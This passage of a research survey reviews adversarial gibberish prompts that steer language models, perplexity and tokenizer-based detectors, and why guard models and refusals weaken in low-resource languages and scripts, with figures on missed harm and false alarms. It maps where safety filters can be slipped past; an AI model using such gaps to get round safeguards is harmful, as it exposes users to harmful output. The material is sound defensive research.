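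Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what each token in an unreadable string contributes. Their main test used 208 ten-token strings, each of which made Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, produce exactly the same continuation as a piece of ordinary text. The researchers deleted or replaced the tokens one at a time.

They could shorten 73% of the strings without changing the continuation. The tokens they removed were often digits, punctuation or bits of code. Among the remaining tokens, they distinguished fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace, from keywords, which had only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland". The last token mattered most. It almost always had to stay as it was, and it usually led naturally into the continuation, as an ordinary word would.

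Some replacements had effects a reader could have predicted. One string containing the word "feather" produced a continuation that ended "as if they were a single bird". When the researchers replaced "feather" with "bands", the last word became "band". Such changes were rare, but they suggest that the model treats at least some strings as combinations of parts.

The order of the tokens also mattered, not just which tokens the string contained. Shuffling them produced a continuation that had almost no overlap with the original one (0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place).

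Ordinary text behaved in much the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in ordinary prompts without changing the continuation, and shuffling the remaining tokens was as destructive as it was for the unreadable strings. Those strings seem to work because of the way language models process all text.

Melamed and colleagues had come to a different conclusion about fillers. In their test, replacing a token generally changed the output more in an evil twin than in an ordinary prompt, which suggested that even the strange tokens were important. But they tried only one replacement, a marker for unknown words. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 and found that 76% of tokens had at least one harmless substitute. The two results are compatible, because a token can be replaceable by some words and not by others.

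### How much order the strings contain

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied strings of 20 tokens that made Vicuna or Llama 2 produce a chosen sentence. Only about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in that sentence, and strings that shared more tokens with it were not clearly more successful. This seems to be only weak evidence against the keyword explanation, because counting exact matches misses related words. For example, strings for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which the sentences did not.

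They also measured conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token when the one before it is known:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) × log [p(x, y) / p(x)]

In this formula, p(x, y) is the share of neighbouring pairs that consist of token x followed by token y, and p(x) is the share that begin with x. Lower values mean the text is more predictable. Cherepanova and Zou report 13.35 for random tokens, 13.08 for the gibberish strings and 12.06 for natural prompts. On this measure, the gibberish is about a fifth of the way from random tokens to natural prompts.

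The exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is small. The study covered 800 target sentences, which gives at most about 16,000 tokens of gibberish for each model, from a vocabulary of 32,000. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens therefore occur once or never, and a few repeated pairs could explain much of the difference. The result does suggest that the strings are not completely random, which their success already implied.

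Whatever order they have is fragile. Deleting or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the strings that had worked.

### Different activity for the same answer

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found large differences between how language models process unreadable strings and how they process ordinary text. We might not expect this if the strings worked through ordinary keywords. The researchers asked two small models factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to, using human-written prompts and machine-made text prompts found by a search. One machine-made prompt put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of the place. In the larger model, the machine-made text prompts gave the right answer 46% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the human-written ones.

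The researchers then recorded which of the models' internal units became active. The overlap in active units, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. Units typical of human prompts responded mainly to ordinary English words. In the smaller model, many units typical of machine-made text responded to programming terms and symbols. In the larger model, more of them responded to ordinary words, so the difference may shrink as models grow.

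In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied evil twins in 17 open models. In models trained to follow instructions, the internal representations of a twin and its original started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. A small classifier trained on a model's internal activations could tell twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy. But when the researchers switched off the activations that best separated the two groups, the effect was generally no worse for twins than for ordinary prompts.

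These findings are compatible with the keyword explanation. A string full of brackets and code fragments should activate units that respond to code, even if the words "aerate soil" determine the answer. The distinct activity shows that the model receives unusual text, but not that a separate mechanism extracts the meaning.

Kervadec and colleagues also found that human prompts with similar embeddings tended to give the same answers (a correlation of 0.58 in the larger model). The correlation was only 0.18 when human prompts were compared with machine-made text prompts. A filter that compares a new prompt's embedding with those of known forbidden prompts could therefore miss an unreadable prompt that has the same effect.

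### Do the strings have a meaning of their own?

The strings carry information. In Duan and colleagues' tests, models recovered invented facts that were not in their training data from strings made with other models. So a text can have a meaning for a model that most people would never find in it.

But most of that meaning seems to come from ordinary words that survived the search, along with related words, foreign words and some useful ordering. The strings worked much less well without the original tokens, especially on arithmetic, where the relations between words matter. Whether people can read the strings also depends partly on how hard they try. When Rakotonirina and colleagues marked the tokens that looked important to them, they tended to choose those with few substitutes, although they could see the continuation at the time.

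There is little reason to call these strings a language, because none of the studies provides rules for writing a new string without a search, and small changes to an existing string usually stop it from working. Duan and colleagues' second training experiment is the best evidence that the strings share patterns, but a model that has learned to ignore junk and reorder keywords would also do better on that test.

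### Detecting text by its improbability

Even if an unreadable string carries a perfectly ordinary meaning, it makes for very improbable text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | all earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. In Kervadec and colleagues' larger model, the average perplexity was about 400 for human prompts and 30,300 for machine-made ones. The middle 95% ranged from 40 to 1,480 for human prompts and from 2,000 to 911,300 for machine-made ones. A filter that flagged everything above 1,700 would have misclassified very few prompts. Cherepanova and Zou likewise found their strings were as improbable as random tokens.

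A perplexity filter can miss a short string of gibberish in a long prompt, because perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens. If 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and 20 tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of 60,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 100. A filter can avoid this by calculating perplexity separately for each short stretch of text, as Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. The paper also notes that the check may need no extra computation, since the model calculates the token probabilities anyway.

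The main drawback of filtering by perplexity is false alarms. Kervadec and colleagues' human prompts were short English phrases about well-defined facts, which makes them unusually easy to separate from gibberish. Real users also paste in computer code, web addresses and formulas, which can all have high perplexity, according to the Gemini paper. A list of Latin bird names could cause the same problem. An operator could set a higher threshold for code, but machine-made strings often contain many code fragments and might then pass too.

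*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a test that needs less compute because it runs only a tokenizer. Tokenizers split rare strings into short pieces, so disguised text, such as a cipher, tends to have fewer characters per token. By this measure, "pelican" looks suspicious when a tokenizer splits it into three pieces, which average 2.3 characters. Rare surnames would have the same problem. The five tokens of "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" average six characters, so the test would probably let this string through. It seems better suited to ciphers than to strings that a search has built from whole tokens.

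Probes could instead use the differences in internal activity. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest running one partway through the model, before the model finishes processing the prompt. However, high accuracy on pairs of twins and ordinary prompts doesn't measure how often the probe would flag harmless code or an unfamiliar language.

An operator could also alter prompts slightly instead of blocking them. Removing all punctuation broke 97% of Cherepanova and Zou's strings for Llama 2. But removing punctuation would ruin computer code, and it might do little against strings like Duan and colleagues', which keep many of the original words.

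Detecting improbable text could be useful because, according to Cherepanova and Zou, the models' safety training offered little protection against gibberish prompts. But it only helps if the harmful prompt is improbable. Nando Tezoh and colleagues' readable questions worked almost as well as the originals, and a perplexity filter would be unlikely to flag them.

Harmless text in other languages presents the opposite problem. A low-resource language, one with little text in models' training data, can look improbable to a model even when every speaker finds it clear. On the related task of detecting AI-written text, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tested detectors in 18 languages and found that competing methods largely failed on non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic and Greek, and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. Its own method, which compares a text's perplexity before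 and after shuffling, performed much better and raised almost no false alarms. The same comparison might help separate gibberish from unfamiliar languages, since shuffling should disrupt a real sentence more than a text that is already disordered.

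## Why safety filters weaken outside English

A safety filter may miss harmful questions in Swahili or block harmless ones, even though tens of millions of people can read the language and the model behind the filter may be able to answer in it.

The mismatch comes from the training data. A language model learns from a vast amount of ordinary text in many languages. A filter also needs examples labelled harmful or harmless, and most of these are in English. Developers often build filters on models already trained on several languages, so some of what a filter learns from English examples carries over to other languages, but the amount varies a lot.

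Researchers call a text classifier that protects a language model a guard model, and often score it with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts the guard flags, FP is the number of harmless prompts it flags, and FN is the number of harmful prompts it misses. A guard that flags 80 of 100 harmful prompts, along with 20 harmless ones, scores 160/200, or 80 on a scale from 0 to 100.

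*OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard, a guard trained on English examples, scored 93.9 on English prompts from a collection of toxic text, 80.3 on Spanish prompts, 53.1 on Japanese and 17.3 on Arabic. Llama Guard 3, another guard, scored between 46 and 51 in every language listed, so a small gap between languages can mean that a guard does badly in all of them.

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that language models were much more likely to produce harmful content when requests were in low-resource languages, about three times as likely in one comparison. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews these studies.

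### Separating the causes of a failure

A high failure rate in Swahili could mean that a model is unsafe in general, that it handles Swahili badly, or that a few prompts cause trouble only in Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They studied refusals that developers train into the language model itself, not separate guard models. A shortage of safety examples outside English probably affects both.

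The study used 315 English prompts meant to elicit harmful content, along with translations into nine other languages. It tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at different randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded.

The analysis relies on item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that a hard exam doesn't make good students look weak. Here the students are model configurations and a correct answer is a safe one:

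P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much its safety changes in this language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

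The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If the model is slightly less safe in Swahili (δ = −0.2) and the language adds some difficulty (γ = 0.3), the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt also has a gap of its own (τ = 1), the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. The failure rate therefore rises from 12% to 38%, but that rate alone doesn't show that most of the increase comes from the gap specific to this prompt.

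The method can separate these quantities because every model answers every prompt in every language. If a model fails everywhere, θ is low. If most models do worse on most prompts in one language, γ is high. If most models fail on one prompt in one language but not in others, τ is high.

Raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount would leave all the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues held τ close to zero for the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages. They also kept the other values of τ small unless the data strongly supported larger ones.

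### Failures that differ by model and prompt

English was the safest language, as expected, for some models but not for others. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Misunderstood requests probably don't explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of responses, and calculated that correcting for them would change the failure rates by less than one percentage point. The pattern also appeared in a second collection of prompts, XSafety, although there it involved more GPT configurations and fewer Grok ones. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for it. The prompts may work best in the language they were originally written in,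 and XSafety doesn't fully rule this out because it also consists of translations.

Particular prompts can cause trouble even in a language that causes little trouble overall. In Javanese, 44% of prompts had a prompt-specific gap (τ) larger than the language's overall effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons, rather than abstract ones such as discrimination.

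Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered more in extreme cases. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A model can answer that innocently, but a grader judging against the original request may mark the answer unsafe. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found notable problems in 11% of them, although the dataset's creators had described the translations as native.

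Culture may explain some of the rest. Native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these 12 referred to American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this is, and the study had no comparison group of perfectly translated prompts with small gaps.

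Separating the causes helps predict results for a new language. When Zhang and colleagues left a whole language out of the data, their full analysis predicted its results with an AUROC of 0.875, while simple failure rates by language did no better than chance. When they left out a model family instead, the average result for each prompt and language was a slightly better predictor than the full analysis (0.863 compared with 0.834). The models are no longer current, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the rankings.

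These results describe only behaviour, so they don't show whether a model that gives an unsafe answer in Javanese failed to represent the harm internally or represented it and answered anyway.

### Harm that a translated word list misses

An operator could try to cover more languages by translating a list of forbidden words. Sabadin and colleagues tested this approach along with four learned systems in 11 languages. Their word list, HurtLex, covers more than 50 languages and was translated semi-automatically from an Italian source.

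The test used hateful statements that contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to object to it. Native speakers wrote or checked the statements. The table shows results for the word list and two guards, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard. Each cell gives the share of harmless statements flagged, then the share of hateful statements missed.

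| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 37% / 63% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| Polish | 14% / 85% | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The word list missed every hateful statement in Arabic and Hindi. It missed the Hindi statements because its Hindi words are in Devanagari, the usual script for the language, while the test used the Latin letters that many people use online. A longer list would not necessarily have been better. In English, where the list had the best coverage, it caught hateful statements largely because they named a group of people, and those names also triggered many of the false alarms.

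The guards did much better in most languages than in Arabic and Hindi. Averaged over nine languages, the AUROC was 0.65 for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both guards in the table. The larger guards reached only 0.59 in Arabic, and their 0.54 in Hindi was barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Native speakers could tell the hateful statements from the harmless ones in the same Arabic set, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each kind) of 0.86.

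Qwen3Guard's weakness in Arabic would be easy to overlook from its results on the toxic prompts reported in *OpenGuardrails*, where the 8B version scored about 88 in Arabic and 92 in English. The two tests measure different things, but together they suggest that a guard can recognise openly toxic Arabic while missing hatred expressed without the usual vocabulary.

The Hindi row also shows why false alarms alone are a poor measure of fairness. All three systems flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in English, but they also missed far more hateful ones. If an audit counted only false alarms, Hindi speakers would appear to be among the best served.

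These results call for caution because developers designed the guards to judge requests to a language model, not hate speech, and the hateful statements in each language came from only about 20 sentence templates. The researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. They argue that filters should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains, but they did not test such a filter.

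### Training guards on more languages

The most direct fix is to train a guard on labelled examples in more languages. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English dataset, and 0.43 million came from real conversations between people and language models. On the team's own multilingual test, the resulting guard had an F1 score of 87, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3.

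On other tests, the gap between English and other languages varied. On MultiJail, the collection that Zhang and colleagues used, PolyGuard scored 94 in English and 86 in other languages. On XSafety, it scored 72 in English and 35 in other languages. Mixing languages within a prompt, as many bilingual people do, lowered its score on another test from 94 to 89.

Qwen3Guard's stated coverage is much wider, at 119 languages and dialects. But *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists 1.19 million training examples, of which more than 94% are in 13 languages and only about 67,000 are in all the others combined. For most of the 119, the guard must therefore depend mainly on the underlying language model's earlier training and on training examples in other languages. This may work, but it supports a claim of coverage less strongly than labelled examples would.

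The Qwen Team also trained the guard on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, so that it would not treat an ordinary verb like "make" as a sign of harm. A third label, "controversial", covers cases where reasonable policies differ, so an operator can choose a stricter or looser setting.

### Borrowing from related languages

Few developers can collect training examples in a hundred languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a safety filter on 13 languages and relied on similarities between languages to cover 87 others.

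Bansal and Mishra translated the same prompts into 100 languages and used XLM-R, an encoder trained on text in those languages, to compute a vector for each translation. They averaged the vectors for each language and used an algorithm to sort the 100 averages into eight clusters. They then chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster and trained the guard on safety examples translated into those languages.

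The larger version of the guard had an average F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages that were not in its safety training. In a separate experiment, a guard trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 on Assamese, nearly as high as one trained on Assamese (84.7). On Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored slightly higher than the one trained on Sindhi. These results are less surprising given that the Assamese and Sindhi examples were translations of the same English ones, so they contained no new information about what speakers of those languages consider harmful.

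The clusters may matter less than the variety of training languages. On Indian languages, training on Hindi gave 86.3 and training on Chinese gave 82.7. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the two were nearly equal, at 85.8 for Chinese and 85.1 for Hindi. Training on both gave the best average in each group.

These scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. CREST's smaller version scored 93 on MultiJail, but every prompt in MultiJail is meant to be harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, the same guard scored 67.

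### When a script becomes a sign of harm

Translating only the harmful training examples can create a new problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a small open guard that was at first trained this way. The guard learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as probably harmful, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

If every Chinese example in the training data is harmful, the script alone predicts the label perfectly, so training doesn't require the guard to learn what the text says. To fix this, the developers translated each harmful prompt into 46 languages, along with a harmless prompt on the same topic.

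Translating the prompts was difficult. The translating models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and one refusal in Swahili was mistakenly included in the dataset as a translation. More than a quarter of one model's Yoruba output consisted of repeated words. In Amharic, a checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. The developers switched off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which left less quality control in some of the languages where translation was least reliable.

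The repair worked only in part. The table shows error rates for the smaller version of HaloGuard:

| Language group | False alarms | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indian | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The report's text compares these false alarm rates with an English rate of 4.3%, but that rate comes from a different set of tests. In the table, where the figures are directly comparable, most groups have rates close to English, and the high rates are mostly in the last two. A version five times larger still flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts in the Indian group and 52.6% in the Southeast Asian one.

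HaloGuard's developers attribute this to the small share of harmful examples in those two groups, 29% and 30%, compared with 45% in English. But the share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%) and for the European group (27%), and both had far fewer false alarms. The cause is probably something else, perhaps the quality of the translations or how well the underlying model handles the languages.

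The group labels may also be too broad. The overall averages match what PolyGuard's 17-language test would give, and that test includes only one Indian language (Hindi) and one Southeast Asian language (Thai). There are no results for the seven African languages in the training data.

### What translation leaves out

Machine translation can preserve the meaning of a prompt well. Kumar and colleagues asked people to label prompts and their translations as harmful or safe, and the majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual labellers agreed with each other much less, at 0.46. Translation therefore added little disagreement, but it also carried one set of English judgements into 16 other languages.

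An experiment by Kumar and colleagues gives a better idea of what is missing. They trained versions of their guard on translated examples only, on real conversations only, and on both:

| Training data | F1 on their translated test | F1 on outside multilingual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 |

A guard trained on real conversations did as well on outside tests as one trained on more than three times as many translations, but it did much worse on the translated test. Part of that difference arose because the translated training and test prompts came from the same English collection. A guard trained on translations can look better than it is when its developers test it on more translations of the same kind. Filtering out poor translations did not reliably improve the results.

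Bansal and Mishra translated CREST's training data and most of its tests, which weakens both. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection that reflects local norms and did not come from translation, their larger guard scored only 57. The smaller one scored 69, so the extra capacity that helped on translated tests didn't help here.

Translation also tends to produce standard written language. HaloGuard's instructions required Devanagari for Hindi and ruled out Latin letters, so its training set would lack Hindi in Latin letters, the form that the guards in Sabadin and colleagues' test handled worst. *PL-Guard* (2025) notes that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine translation and argues that significant gaps remain even for Polish, which has far more data than most languages. Better tests would need both harmful and harmless prompts, written by native speakers in the scripts and mixtures of languages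 they actually use.

### Image generators in Chinese

An image generator may also be unfamiliar with a language, which changes how much a weak filter matters. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, switched off the external safety filters of seven generators and gave them prompts for unsafe images, first in English and then in Chinese. They generated ten images per prompt and measured the share that an automatic classifier labeled unsafe.

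Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced unsafe images 28% and 20% of the time when prompted in English. They never did so when prompted in Chinese, because they could not interpret the prompts and produced damaged or unrelated pictures instead. Generators built on multimodal language models, which process both text and images, did respond to the Chinese prompts. Janus Pro produced unsafe images 20% of the time in Chinese, down from 61% in English, and VILA-U did so 24% of the time in Chinese.

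A Chinese prompt can be clear to a human reader while its encoder meaning depends entirely on the generator. If a filter misses a prohibited Chinese prompt, little damage results in Stable Diffusion 3.5 because the generator also fails to interpret the prompt, but Janus Pro can produce the prohibited image.

The test used only 30 prompts and one language besides English, and it did not measure how well filters would have caught the Chinese prompts. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audits the safety pipelines of image generators, but it covers dialects. The test's result still matters for operators who replace an older generator with one that uses a multilingual language model. The new generator may act on prompts that the old one could not interpret, so a filter that seemed adequate in Chinese could start letting unsafe pictures through even though the filter had not changed.

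## Whether models represent harm in languages they know poorly

When a language model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it refuses in English, refusal rates like those of Zhang and colleagues can't show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. The model probably needs more training in Swahili if it has no usable information about harm in that language, but it may need only a small adjustment if it does. A filter built on the model's internal vectors also depends on that information.

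Three studies from 2026 looked for it and reached conclusions that seem to conflict, although they used some of the same models and languages.

### A direction for harm

Like CLIP's end-of-text marker, the last token of a prompt to a language model can draw on everything before it, so researchers often treat its vector as a summary of the request. To find what distinguishes harmful requests, they average these vectors over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, then subtract:

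v = (μ_H − μ_N) / |μ_H − μ_N|

Here μ_H is the average vector for harmful prompts and μ_N is the average for harmless ones. Dividing their difference by its length gives v, a vector of length 1 called a harmfulness direction. A new prompt x with vector h(x) gets the score s(x) = h(x) · v, which measures how far h(x) extends in that direction.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the English averages were (10, 5) for harmful prompts and (7, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10, and the average harmless one scores 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. A model that refuses every prompt that scores above 7.5 would handle both correctly.

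Now suppose the Swahili averages are (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (4, 2) for harmless ones, which give scores of 7 and 4. Both scores are below the threshold of 7.5, so the model answers the harmful prompts too. If every prompt scored the same as its group's average, the AUROC in Swahili would be 1 even though the model refused nothing. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 would make the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones.

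Real models have no explicit threshold of this kind. But several studies have found that strengthening or weakening the signal along such a direction makes refusals more or less common, so the direction seems to influence refusals and not just correlate with them.

### An earlier explanation

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) blamed models' failure to refuse harmful prompts outside English on poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They built the PolyRefuse collection by translating English prompts into 13 languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

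To measure separation, they used the silhouette score. For each prompt, it compares the average distance a to prompts in the same group with the average distance b to prompts in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama, it was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. The groups were best separated in English, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba scored higher than German even though the model was far less safe in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggested that the harmful Yoruba prompts were compact but still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

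The silhouette score also uses distance in every dimension. Prompts differ in topic, length and style as well as harmfulness, so two groups can look mixed overall even if one direction separates them almost perfectly.

### Evidence that the signal survives

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested separation along a single direction. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% each counted as high-resource. Six languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) with less than 0.1% each counted as low-resource.

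Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The models differed widely:

| Model | English | Swahili | Amharic | Low-resource average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 22.9% | 4.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 38.6% | 9.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.9% | 86.2% | 72.7% | 70.3% |

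The models also refused about 10% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones (5.4% compared with 4.4%).

These refusal rates don't measure how often the models gave harmful help. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies and was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as non-refusals. A model that misunderstood an Amharic request and produced nonsense would count as having failed to refuse.

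Aziz and colleagues then computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score prompts in all 23. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above 0.5 even in the weakest cases. Some combinations of model and language had a high AUROC even though the model rarely refused.

The scores had also shifted, much as in the two-number example. In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When the researchers raised the scores, the models refused more often, but low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

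### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

If harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, a classifier for a new language may need only a new threshold. Aziz and colleagues took a few harmful and harmless prompts in the target language and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on them. Using just one or two prompts of each kind often improved results on new prompts. Computing a new direction from so few examples usually worked less well, probably because a direction consists of thousands of numbers rather than one.

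Another experiment used a classifier to change the models' behaviour. The classifier combined ten directions instead of one and used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the system strengthened the harmfulness signal inside the model; otherwise, it removed the signal. Average refusal of harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 22.9% to 56.6%.

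The target-language examples weren't always necessary. A version that used only high-resource languages helped Qwen and Gemma, but it made Llama worse at selectively refusing harmful prompts.

About a third of the harmful prompts still got through, for different reasons in each model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of them, but the model didn't refuse even with the stronger signal. The gap between flagging and refusal was especially large for Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts and the model refused 32%.

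This shows that a classifier can extract information about harm from the model, but not that the model itself uses that information. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a model can recognise harm without acting on it. The paper's title is also stronger than its conclusion, which is that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

The harmless prompts are a bigger problem. They came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so a classifier could have separated them from the harmful ones by topic or vocabulary. Aziz and colleagues repeated the test with harmful prompts from other collections, including some that native speakers had written or edited, and the best classifiers still did well. But they kept the harmless prompts from PolyRefuse or translated more of the same kind.

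### Easy and hard negatives

Researchers call the harmless examples in such a test negatives. Easy negatives have little in common with the harmful prompts, while hard negatives use similar words or cover the same topic. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a hard negative because it shares the word "kill" with violent requests but is about stopping a computer program.

A classifier that captures very little of a prompt's meaning can still score well on a test if the harmless prompts are easy to tell from the harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained a classifier using only the words and two-word phrases in English prompts, with harmful examples from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and harmless ones from Alpaca. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.976 on a broad test with new prompts. On 70 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and similar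 phrasing, its AUROC was 0.535, barely better than guessing.

Balani and Panda (2026) made a similar comparison across languages in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. Their easy test paired AdvBench with Alpaca. Their hard test used XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with harmful counterparts. Each test had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, which they machine-translated into nine languages.

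For each test, they trained a probe on the English prompts only and applied it to the translations. They used the layer that worked best in English, which was later in the model for the hard test. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, were:

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
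| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In the hard test, the probe worked well in the first seven languages but much less well in the last three, which Balani and Panda classed as low-resource. In Swahili, Qwen's probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about four times out of five. In Amharic, the 95% confidence interval for this rate ran from 0.496 to 0.601, so the result is compatible with guessing. The easy test showed almost no difference between languages, at least in Qwen.

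### Problems with the comparison

Balani and Panda describe the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", but according to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), that description fits the 250 harmless prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmful prompts by making small changes to the harmless ones, such as replacing a Python process with a person.

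This is probably only a wording mistake, since the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts match the original labels. Swapping the labels throughout would not have changed the AUROCs, because the researchers trained and tested the probe with the same labels.

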